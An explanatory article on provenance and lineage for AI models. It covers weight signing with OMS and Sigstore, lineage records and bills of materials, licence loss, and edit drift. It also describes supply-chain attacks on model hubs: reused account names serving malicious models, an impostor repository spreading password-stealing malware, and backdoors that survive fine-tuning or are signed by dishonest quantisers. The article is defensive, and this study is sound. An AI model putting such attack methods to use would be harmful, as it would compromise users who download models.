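# Provenance and lineage tracking for AI models and data: detecting unauthorised copies, undocumented changes and untraceable outputs

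## What provenance and lineage records are, and the three failures they address

Provenance is information about where a thing came from. *PROV-DM*, a general data model from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing" a thing, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. AI developers adopted the practice from software security. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes a provenance document as metadata about what went into an artifact and how it was made.

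An artifact is any file or product of AI work that people can copy or change. The most valuable one is usually a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model answers. Datasets and generated texts and images are also artifacts. A provenance record is a statement of who made an artifact, when, and from what. A lineage chain links these records so that a reader can trace a model back through every version it was built from. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, recommends starting by asking where an artifact came from, who authored, changed or trained it, which datasets went into it, and which source code produced it.

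Many public models are poorly documented. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models, reports more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million of the models and found that 67% had a model card, the page on which a developer documents a model. A parent model's card was roughly twice as long as the card of a child model derived from it. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, often to looser terms. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, found that almost 70% of models on the site carry no licence at all. Lineage records are probably worse than these figures indicate, because Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from what uploaders had declared, which leaves out any undeclared parents.

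### How developers make one model from another

The simplest operation is copying the weights under a new name or into a new file format. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset, which shifts the weights somewhat. Continued pretraining works the same way but uses a large amount of text, for example to add a language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while keeping the original weights frozen. Developers can share an adapter by itself, but it does nothing without the original model.

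Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them, and needs no further training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes quantisation as changing the numerical values while preserving what the model can do. Pruning shrinks a model by deleting weights or whole structures.

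In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Unlike with the other operations, the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Distillation can also be combined with those operations. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) treats DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a case of data distillation on a Qwen2.5-Math-7B base. The model therefore has two kinds of parent, Alibaba's Qwen family for its starting weights and DeepSeek's R1 for the answers it learned from.

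These steps are routine, and third parties do much of the work. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models for use on personal computers. It had 16.4% of the total, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

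An invented example shows how a lineage builds up over several steps. A laboratory trains a base model, B, and publishes the weights under a licence that requires every derivative to credit B. A medical software firm fine-tunes B on clinic letters and releases the result, F. A hobbyist averages F with another fine-tune of B to make M. A hosting company quantises M to 4 bits, calls the result Q, and sells access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's prompt and returns an answer. One customer receives a paragraph of text, T.

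B → F → M → Q → T

The hosting company stores Q's file but may never have heard of the medical firm. The customer has access only to the API, and the next person to read T has only a paragraph of text.

### Three failures

An unauthorised copy is a copy or derivative made or used without the permission that the owner or licence requires. Suppose the hosting company announces that it trained Q from scratch. Model-sharing sites are unlikely to stop it from making that claim. Cisco, the networking company, notes that claims on these sites often go unverified, and that a model "trained from scratch" may be a modified copy of another. Deriving one model from another is not in itself a breach. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 partly on the open model Kimi 2.5, and whether such use is a breach depends on the original model's terms and whether the builder kept to them.

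Edit drift is the growing gap between an artifact and its record as changes go unrecorded. This is a working term, not an established one. It differs from "model drift", which *What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024) defines as a loss of performance caused by changes in the data or in how inputs relate to outputs. Model drift happens without anyone changing the model.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes the clearest real case. The name deepseek-chat has been available through DeepSeek's API since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times. DeepSeek noted upgrades in its changelog, but a hospital that wrote "we evaluated deepseek-chat" in its safety file now has a record of a model that may no longer exist. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that serve their own models and found none that published enough for an outsider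 to verify that the model on offer is the one its safety documents describe. Their study covers only what outsiders can see, and the companies may well keep better records internally. Even a perfect record of the weights would miss some changes, because, as they point out, a provider can also alter behaviour by rewriting the hidden instructions or routing queries to a different model.

An artifact is untraceable if the person holding it has no available record, mark or test that can tie it to a source. T becomes untraceable to the recipient when the customer pastes it into an unsigned email, unless the text carries a hidden mark that the recipient can read. Whether an artifact is traceable therefore depends on who holds it. The hosting company might find T in its logs, but the recipient has no access to them.

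### Records that travel, and evidence recovered afterwards

There are two ways to address these failures. The first is to attach a record to the artifact when it is made, and the second is to examine the artifact itself later, when the record is missing or suspected to be false.

The download page for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool for spotting related models, has a good example of an attached record. It gives a hash of each file, the code repository that published it, the exact version of the source code, a signed attestation, and an entry number in a public log. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for content provenance, applies the same idea to models and datasets. A signed manifest lists an artifact's "ingredients", such as the compressed file that a dataset was unpacked from.

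A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a change to any bit of the file gives a different one. A digital signature links the file to its signer. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The check does not establish that the statement in the file is true, because the hosting company could also sign a false account of Q.

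Hashes can also identify only exact copies. However small the fine-tune, F's hash has nothing in common with B's. The same limit applies to data. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a system for tracking individual records in training datasets. In one test, the researchers edited 10% of a dataset's text, deleted 5% of the lines and added 5% new ones. Matching by hash recovered the provenance of 85–87% of the original lines. Comparing meaning recovered another 10–13%, and the remaining 2–4% needed tracking again by hand.

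Evidence recovered from the artifact is statistical because it has to tolerate changes of this sort. How much a tester can do depends first on access. With white-box access, a tester can read the weights, so someone with Q's file can compare its weights with B's. With black-box access, a tester can only send queries and read the answers. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, distinguish a case with even less access, in which a person has some text but cannot query anything, like the reader of T.

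Kuditipudi and colleagues also frame the question as a statistical test. They assume that the suspect model or text is independent of the original, then ask how badly the evidence fits that assumption. The usual measure is a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least this strong if the two were unrelated. It is often misread as the probability that they are unrelated, which can lead to serious errors. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the company VAIL, gives an example. The researchers sorted 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models into three groups, according to whether NVIDIA's documentation listed their base weights as Qwen's, NVIDIA's or Llama's. For each model, they found the 100 models that behaved most like it and measured what share of those were Qwen models. The average was 28.1% for the Qwen group, 20.4% for the NVIDIA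 group and 3.9% for the Llama group, which is the order the documentation would predict. To test whether this could be luck, they shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. Only one shuffle gave an ordering as strong, for a p-value of 0.00002. That is strong evidence that behaviour tracks documented ancestry across the 46 models, but it does not prove anything about the descent of any single model.

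A false positive rate is the share of unrelated artifacts examined that a test wrongly reports as related. Even a rate of one in a thousand produces 2,000 false matches when the test is run against 2 million unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes a test of this kind, warns that wrong attributions could lead to unwarranted legal accusations against honest open-source developers.

Neither approach does much to prevent copying. A signature can keep an altered file from being loaded, but only if somebody checks it and rejects files that fail. It can't stop a thief from discarding the signature and running the weights privately. Many developers never sign their models. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Hugging Face's signing option sees little use, probably because managing keys is laborious and slows uploads. Recovered evidence arrives only after the copy exists, and usually after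 it is in use, though it may deter people who expect someone to look.

### One attempt to define descent

Testing whether one model derives from another requires a definition of derivation. Cisco published its *Model Provenance Constitution* in 2026 because licensors, standards bodies and laboratories were giving different answers for the same pair of models. Its central rule is that two models count as related only if the trained weights of one can be traced, through a series of causal steps, to the weights of the other or to a common ancestor.

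Any one of five conditions is enough to meet that definition: training that starts from another model's weights, distillation from a teacher, mechanical transformation such as quantisation or merging, byte-for-byte identity, or any sequence of these. A further list gives nine ways this happens in practice. Most are the operations described above, but models whose developers changed the vocabulary or the structure while keeping inherited weights have separate entries.

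Eight exclusions cover pairs of models that look related but are not. Open LLaMA reproduces the architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) of Meta's Llama-2, but its makers trained it from scratch, so it is independent. Two sizes of the same family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, also count as independent, as do similarly named models trained from scratch on different corpora, such as T5 and mT5. The other five exclusions are separate training runs from the same random seed, designs that different teams reached independently, coincidentally equal dimensions, a shared vocabulary, and a shared training objective. Cisco also rules out shared training data.

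For evidence, the Constitution accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the weights files, or authoritative third-party analysis. Similar architecture and similar names are not enough. (Cisco's own detection tool sits awkwardly with this, since its first stage classes two models with identical architecture specifications as related.)

The treatment of distillation is the most contestable part. The definition is based on weights, yet it counts a student model as a descendant even though the student may inherit none. Training on synthetic data from another model does not count by itself, as Chang and colleagues explain. But the two can be the same act, since collecting a million of Q's answers and training a model on them could be described as either. The Constitution lists synthetic data pipelines among its open questions. Other sources treat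 distillation differently. The family trees of Laufer and colleagues have links for fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantisations, but none for distillation. A draft licence under discussion in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, covers both distillation and synthetic data generation where the purpose is to replicate the original.

Some evidence suggests that the excluded influences are real. NVIDIA documents using Qwen models to generate synthetic training data. In the Nemotron study, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the behavioural neighbours of models with NVIDIA's own base weights, against 14.9% expected by chance. When Cisco compared weights instead, the share was about what chance would give (11.9% against 12.0%). Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teacher models might explain the difference between the two results, but the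 methods used different catalogues of models and the study cannot settle the question. Excluding shared data is still reasonable for licensing, where counting it could link a huge number of models trained on the same public web text. For security, data records have to be kept separately, because two models trained on the same poisoned dataset can share a flaw without sharing any weights.

The fifth condition, which lets derivation pass down any number of steps, is also a choice. According to *Elenchus* (2026), W3C did not require this in its model, and the decision was among the most debated in the model's design. Under Cisco's rule, if someone merges Q into another model at a weight of 1%, the result counts as a descendant of B, just as F does.

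When the evidence is unclear, the Constitution labels a pair independent. Cisco's reasoning is that a false match has immediate consequences, such as a licensing accusation, while manual review and later audits will catch a missed match. That seems right for accusations, but it is much less convincing for a security team that has just learned of a backdoor in B and needs to know whether Q has it too. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted backdoors survived fine-tuning, and for that team a missed match is the worse mistake. Cisco gives no figures for how often later audits catch missed matches.

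## Signing a model so that changes can be detected

Signing lets a user check, before running a model, that the files are the ones its publisher released. Software publishers have relied on the same cryptography for decades, but it needed some adaptation for models because each one is a folder of files, often tens of gigabytes. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025).

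### From a folder of files to one signature

The publisher's software first computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from a group of AI and security companies, suggests one hash for a small model, one per file for a larger model, and separate hashes for portions of the largest files. Separate hashes allow a computer to process many pieces at once and users to check only the files they need, which is useful when a site offers the same model in several formats.

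The software then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The same list in a different order would have a different hash, so the software puts the manifest into a fixed form before signing it. OMS stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, along with whatever a verifier needs to check the signer's identity. The publisher doesn't have to alter the model, and the method works for any file format. The signature file for IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a 17.6 GB model, is only 11.1 kB.

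To verify the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file and confirms that every hash matches the one in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with an earlier Granite model. After signing and verifying the model, the tester deleted one small file, config.json, and left the weights unchanged. The next check failed with a signature mismatch.

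The manifest is a compromise between signing each file separately and signing the whole model as one package. Signing files separately would be simpler, but a user could then combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights and every signature would still pass. Signing one package prevents that, but users have to download and check the whole model even if they need only part of it.

Hashing takes time, which gives people a reason to skip it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, a model 100 times larger would take about 43 minutes. The standard method is slow because it works through a file in sequence. Gan and Ghodsi instead split the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hash the blocks in parallel on a graphics processor, then hash the results in pairs until one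 value remains (a Merkle tree). Their method was up to 269 times faster with the SHA-3 hash function, but at most 30 times faster with the more common SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions. For datasets, they add up the hashes of the individual items. The total is the same in any order, so a developer can check data that the training software has shuffled.

### Whose signature it is

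A signature only shows that somebody held a particular secret key. The user also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the publisher, and OMS supports several ways to provide one. With a bare key, the publisher has to get the matching public key to users through a channel they trust. A self-signed certificate attaches a name to the key, but only the publisher vouches for that name. A certificate authority can vouch for it as a third party. In all three cases the publisher has to guard a secret key, often for years, and anyone who steals it can sign in the publisher's name.

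The tampering that users can detect depends on how they get the certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's public certificate from the web address of its model catalogue. Checking a model's signature against that certificate will expose tampering on a mirror site or on the user's disk. But an attacker who controlled the catalogue could presumably replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

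Sigstore, a public signing service for open-source software, removes the need for signers to keep a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The signer, either a person or an automated training job, proves their identity through an existing account. Sigstore's certificate authority checks that proof and issues a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log. The publisher ships the model with the certificate and proof that the log contains the entry.

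The certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads the model, but the log entry shows that the signer used it while it was valid. The log also makes signing visible, so an insider with a valid login can still sign a model but can't do so secretly. The company will find out only if someone is watching the log for its name. Sigstore's announcement therefore overstates the protection when it claims that this visibility prevents rogue employees from passing off their own models as the company's.

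Short-lived certificates also shift the risk to the login or the build system. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, accepts uploads under a similar scheme. Its documentation warns that a weakness in the publisher's automated workflow can be as damaging as a stolen credential.

### A flipped bit and a quantised copy

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example signs its base model, B, which consists of three files. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters (a real SHA-256 hash has 64).

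| File | Signed manifest | After one bit flips | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | e903 | 41ab |
| Configuration | 52d8 | 52d8 | b6f0 |
| Tokenizer | a04f | a04f | a04f |

Verification fails if even one bit of the weights changes. The manifest shows which file doesn't match, but not whether the change matters. A single flipped bit might have no visible effect on the model's answers, but it would produce the same kind of mismatch as a backdoor.

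Quantisation rewrites the weights file and often adds settings to the configuration, so verification fails here too, although nobody has done anything wrong. Whoever quantised B has to sign the new files, and should name B as the parent by including the hash of B's manifest.

The new signature therefore carries more than one kind of claim. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three. An integrity claim is that a model has a given hash. A provenance claim is that someone made the model by a given process from given inputs, such as "4-bit quantisation of B". A property claim is about something else, such as the model's score on a benchmark. Since a signature cannot show that any of these claims is true, the Coalition leaves users to decide whom to trust, and to stop trusting anyone whose claims turn out to be false. This works reasonably well for benchmark scores, which other people can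 test, but less well for claims that nobody can easily check.

The Coalition also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation treats the model as an opaque file and ties its contents to its creator's identity. At the second, a model's signature refers to the signatures of the models and data the model depends on, which produces a lineage chain. At the third, signed statements describe how the model was made and which rules it complies with, in a form that software can check. A company could then block any model trained on data it doesn't trust. Public practice is probably still mostly at the first level. When OMS came out in June 2025, its optional section for extra information was not yet supported.

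### Checking that a quantised model came from its parent

A provenance claim about quantisation should be relatively easy to test, because a sceptic could repeat the process and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried this for GGUF, a popular file format for running quantised models on personal computers. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained suitable files. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding) appeared to be available. None of the 198 recorded the software environment that produced the file, and the format has no field for it.

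Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher, but the model cards gave enough information for only one. They then supplied two settings missing from the cards: the exact precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, and whether the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into a single step, which rounds once instead of twice. That small rounding difference can change the scale the quantiser uses for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes in the file. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older release of the software, and they never found the right environment for it.

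So the zero out of 198 reflects how the files were documented, and doesn't show that they are impossible to reproduce. By Liu and Tsai's count, someone willing to guess the environment could reproduce at least three of them. The remedy, turning off the merged arithmetic, also seems to affect the model little. It made the output identical on both kinds of processor they compared, and raised the model's perplexity (its average error in predicting text) by only 0.06%. Publishers would also have to share the calibration file itself. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, the values differed by a few thousandths of a percent, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays.

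Until publishers record these details, a quantiser's signature mostly proves who quantised the model. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantiser can validly sign a backdoored file. Reproducing the file would expose a backdoor added during quantisation, but not malicious weights in the parent model.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, before OMS was formally launched, and displays a "Signed" badge on the models' pages. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a later prototype in which Google's Kaggle signed models automatically at upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checked the signatures itself and displayed the result. Such a signature shows which account uploaded the files, so it cannot reveal whether the files were tampered with before upload or whether a thief was using the account.

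Hugging Face matters most because of its size, but it has been slower to adopt signing. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site supported signatures on individual uploads (git commits) but had no stated policy on signing. Maven Central, a registry for Java software, has required signatures since 2005.

Signing models on Hugging Face still seems to be optional for publishers in 2026. IBM released its Granite 4.0 models there in early October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*) and announced signatures for all of them. The page for granite-4.1-8b lists the signature among the other files but doesn't show that Hugging Face has checked it. The "verified" label on that page is beside the latest commit. In its verification instructions, IBM still describes model signing as experimental and warns that changes may break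 existing tools.

In June 2026 Hugging Face began letting automated build systems upload models without a stored access token, according to its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This removes a secret that could be stolen, but it doesn't provide a signature that people who download the model can check.

Probably few users verify model signatures. To follow NVIDIA's procedure, a user has to install a tool, download the model and its signature, fetch a certificate and run a command. Hugging Face's suggested code for loading granite-4.1-8b is two lines long and doesn't check the signature.

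### Reused names and impostor repositories

Even a user who checks a model's signature has to know whose signature to expect, and several attacks on model hubs exploit confusion about this. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again. They looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered after the original authors' accounts were gone. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing hidden code under the old model's name, and deployed it. Both times, the code gave them remote access to the environment running the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to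 models by names that could be taken over in the same way.

Transfers of ownership are harder to notice. When a company transfers its models to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the company then deletes its old account, an attacker can register the name, and the attacker's model replaces the redirect. The software keeps working throughout, so its users have no reason to suspect anything. Google began daily scans for abandoned models after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, but in September they wrote that the risk still existed.

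They recommend tying software to one exact version of a model by its commit identifier. An attacker's new repository would not contain that version, so loading would fail. Requiring a signature should also work, but only if it must be the original publisher's, because attackers can sign their own uploads. Signing by the hub, as in Kaggle's trial, needs particular care. If the hub identified signers by account name alone and allowed names to be reused, the attacker's signature would carry the victim's name.

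Other attackers pick a plausible name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the security company found on 7 May 2026. The fake repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a file from the repository. On Windows, that file installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

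The malicious code was in a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum. The code first turned off a security check on the network connection, then downloaded the attacker's commands. A check supplied with a model is worthless if the publisher is the attacker, so users need a verification tool from another source. They also need to establish OpenAI's signing identity in advance, because "Open-OSS" could have legitimately signed its repository under its own name.

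Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, an earlier investigation, found impostors of Facebook, Visa and SpaceX, and noted that the badge is easy to overlook on the website and invisible to anyone who downloads a model through code.

### Copies, memory and outputs

The Coalition for Secure AI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, giving the example that if a producer signs everything it releases, nobody can pass off another model as that producer's work. This protects against forgery, but someone who has copied the producer's weights usually wants to hide the connection and can replace the signature with their own. The original signature is still evidence that the producer had those exact weights by a certain date, at least if a public log recorded it.

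A valid signature is also little evidence of a model's quality or safety. For example, NVIDIA's badge on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published those files. It doesn't show whether the model has a dangerous flaw or whether the files match Meta's originals.

Changes can also go undetected if they happen before signing or after verification. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication, and verifying just before loading, because someone could alter the files on disk after an earlier check. Gan and Ghodsi verify later still, by hashing the weights as they arrive in the graphics processor's memory. Their design covers tampering up to that moment and assumes that the user's verification software is sound. To detect later changes to the weights in memory, the operator would have to repeat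 the check or use hardware that can attest to what is running.

Customers who use a model only through an API have no files to hash. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif observes that Sigstore's model signatures cover stored files but not a model's outputs, and that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

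## Recording how each version descends from earlier ones

A signature identifies one version of a model, and a lineage chain connects that version to earlier ones. Each record in the chain lists the inputs to one step, the process, a hash of the output and the party responsible. The output of one step is an input to the next, so its hash appears in both records and links them.

The table shows such records for the invented lineage, again with invented hashes. The hobbyist made M by averaging F with G, a second fine-tune of B.

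| Output | Inputs | Process | Output hash | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Training datasets | Training from scratch | 3fa2 | Laboratory |
| F | B (3fa2), clinic letters | Fine-tuning | 91c7 | Medical software firm |
| G | B (3fa2), chat transcripts | Fine-tuning | 6d0b | Another developer |
| M | F (91c7), G (6d0b) | Weight averaging | 0be4 | Hobbyist |
| Q | M (0be4) | 4-bit quantisation | d86d | Hosting company |

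To trace Q, a reader looks for the record whose output is 0be4, then for the records of M's two inputs, and so on back to B. Hashes work better than names for this because M's record will still point to the old model if the medical firm later publishes a new one under F's name.

### Build records for training

Software developers already have formats for such records. In-toto is a format for signed statements, each of which identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google released in 2021 and later gave to OpenSSF, defines a standard claim about how the file was built. The claim covers the type of build, the parameters the user supplied, the files the build fetched (its dependencies) and the platform that ran it. For M, the build type would be weight averaging, the mixing proportions would be parameters, F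 and G would be dependencies, and the platform would be the hobbyist's computer.

A reader has to trust the platform, because it writes the record. A company's build service can write records that the company's developers can't edit, but a hobbyist working on their own computer can put anything in the record. Even a trusted platform's record can omit inputs. SLSA's Build Level 3 requires the record to include all of the user's parameters, but listing every dependency is only "best effort". If a training script downloads B partway through a run, the record could therefore omit B and still meet Level 3.

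Such gaps are more likely in training than in ordinary software builds. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that training often consists of improvised steps across several systems, with no central script. Because runs are long and expensive, many training libraries also let engineers add data or code to a run already in progress. People also clean, copy and extend datasets, often without assigning a new version number.

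Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to capture lineage. The libraries that load data and save models can log what they do, but they miss any file that a developer reads in some other way. Low-level storage logs cover every file access, but it is hard to tell which accesses belong to which model. The most thorough option is to run training in a sandbox that blocks any file not on a declared list. This only works if an organisation makes all its teams use the sandbox, and Google found it difficult to add provenance tracking to existing training workflows.

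*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes publishing a training record as in-toto statements. The record would cover the datasets and how the developer sampled them, the code, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the hardware, and the times and logs of the run. SLSA can record most of this, since a dataset can be a dependency like any other file, but Tan and colleagues find that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook data lineage and how models evolve. Practice seems to be even further behind. The abstract of a talk at an October OpenSSF (2026) event describes AI models as still outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials, with fragmented lineage and training environments that nobody can verify.

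### Bills of materials and parent tags

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that went into an AI system. Unlike a build record, which describes one run, it describes the finished product and can include the product's licence, intended use and test results.

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a security foundation, and its version 1.7 became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). Its "pedigree" field records a model's ancestors. In an example from CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, the entry for a text-to-speech model lists the phoneme model it was built on, with links to that model's own bill of materials and to a record of how its developer made it. The training datasets have separate entries. Software can follow these links from child to parent, so CycloneDX is well suited to tracking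 lineage if publishers fill in the fields.

SPDX (2024) also covers models, datasets, provenance and licences. However, a developer would describe fine-tuning in its *informationAboutTraining* field, which holds free text, so software can't reliably search it for every model fine-tuned from B. To conform to SPDX's *AI* profile, a document needs only two licence entries for each AI package: the licence the supplier declared and the one the document's author concluded was correct. A conforming document could therefore leave out the parent model and all the training data.

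Model hubs offer simpler records. On Hugging Face, an uploader can tag a model with its parent, training datasets, licence and method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging. These tags are easy to search, but they omit the training settings and the order in which the developer used the data. The parent tag gives only a name, which may later refer to different files. In all of these formats, the publisher decides what to declare.

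### Finding the descendants of a backdoored model

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in B. The laboratory searches for every record that lists 3fa2 as an input, and finds F and G. It then searches for records that list F or G, which leads to M, and a final search leads to Q. The laboratory can warn all four developers. Fine-tuning or merging may have weakened the backdoor, so any of the four models may not have it, but each one needs testing.

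Now suppose the hobbyist uploaded M without naming its parents. The search returns F and G and then stops. The hosting company correctly recorded that Q came from M, but it gets no warning, because the missing link is one step above its record. If the company searches upwards from Q instead, it reaches M and finds no parents listed, just as it would for a model trained from scratch.

How much a search misses depends on which link is missing. If the medical firm had failed to declare B as F's parent, the search would have missed F but still reached M and Q through G. When a model has only one parent, as most do, a single omission hides that model and all its descendants. The laboratory would then have to recover the link by comparing weights.

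Cisco describes a related problem with company inventories. A security team that lists its models by publisher could search for the laboratory's name and find nothing, because F, G, M and Q all have other publishers.

### How many models declare their parents and data

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of these declarations, based on the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face as of 8 August 2025. The metadata listed a base model for 568,496 models (29.6%) and training datasets for 136,890 (7.1%).

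Some of the other 70.4% correctly have no parent tag, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. Many uploads are probably experiments that nobody else uses, since only 7.7% of the models had received even one "like". The figure for datasets is harder to justify, because every model learned from some data. However, a quantised or merged model usually has no new training data of its own, and some developers may describe their data in the text of the model card, which a count of tags would miss.

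*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much lineage these gaps hide. In its set of 317,133 language models, uploaders had left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file, which describes the model's structure. Configuration files help because developers tend to change them in predictable ways, such as adding quantisation settings when they quantise a model. The predictions raised the number of chains with a known reuse method from 31,795 to 131,788, so about three quarters of those chains had been untraceable from the declared metadata. Because the added entries are guesses, they are a reasonable guide to the size of the gap but weak evidence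 about any particular model.

### How licence terms get lost

Jewitt and colleagues also traced licence terms along 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. They focused on the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause, which allow almost any reuse but require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice.

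Publishers of datasets and models usually omit the full licence text or the copyright notice, so developers downstream can't preserve it. In chains where the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels, only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models came with both, against 74.2% of applications. The 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample did no better, including both with 7 of their 462 models and datasets. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that site design may explain why applications do better, since GitHub users expect a licence file while Hugging Face users pick a licence label for the model card.

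Even when the original had both, developers rarely kept the notice. The dataset's notice carried over to the model in 16 of 58 cases (27.59%), and the model's notice carried over to the application in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%). The first sample is small. The second figure may make breaches look more common than they are, because the researchers identified applications by code that loads a model by name, and an application that downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs may not be redistributing it. They also searched for the exact wording of each notice, so they would have missed any that a developer had rephrased. They describe their results as evidence of legal risk and don't judge whether anyone broke a licence.

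Some developers replace the licence terms altogether. Ajibode and colleagues judged 34.8% of the licence sequences they found to be incompatible, or 36.8% after filling the gaps. The most common conflict was between a parent that bars commercial use and a child that allows it. The share of models affected could be quite different, because these percentages are based on distinct sequences, and one that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 10,000 times. The most common sequence, with about a third of the completed chains, was simply Apache 2.0, which involves no conflict.

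### Edit drift in models

Records that were complete when written can still become wrong. The most common cause of edit drift is a fine-tune that nobody records. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that enterprises rarely record how they alter models after downloading them, though it gives no figures. Suppose a hospital approves model F and its staff then fine-tune it every month on recent letters. After six months, the hospital's inventory still lists F with its licence and safety tests, but nobody has tested the model now in use.

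Silently replacing a model, as happened with deepseek-chat, produces the same mismatch without any action by the user. Datasets have the same problem. If a developer records that a model was "trained on the clinic letters dataset" and someone later removes 5,000 letters from that dataset, the record no longer identifies what the model learned from.

Lost licence terms are also a form of drift. If the hobbyist leaves the required credit to B out of M's model card, the hosting company may breach B's licence without having seen it.

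### Agents that change after approval

An agent is a model that can act through tools such as email or a web browser, usually with standing instructions and often with a memory that lasts between conversations. The tools, instructions and memory can all change while the weights stay the same. If the hospital approves an agent to draft letters and the IT department later lets it send them, the model's hash and lineage chain will not reflect the change, even though it considerably alters the agent's risks.

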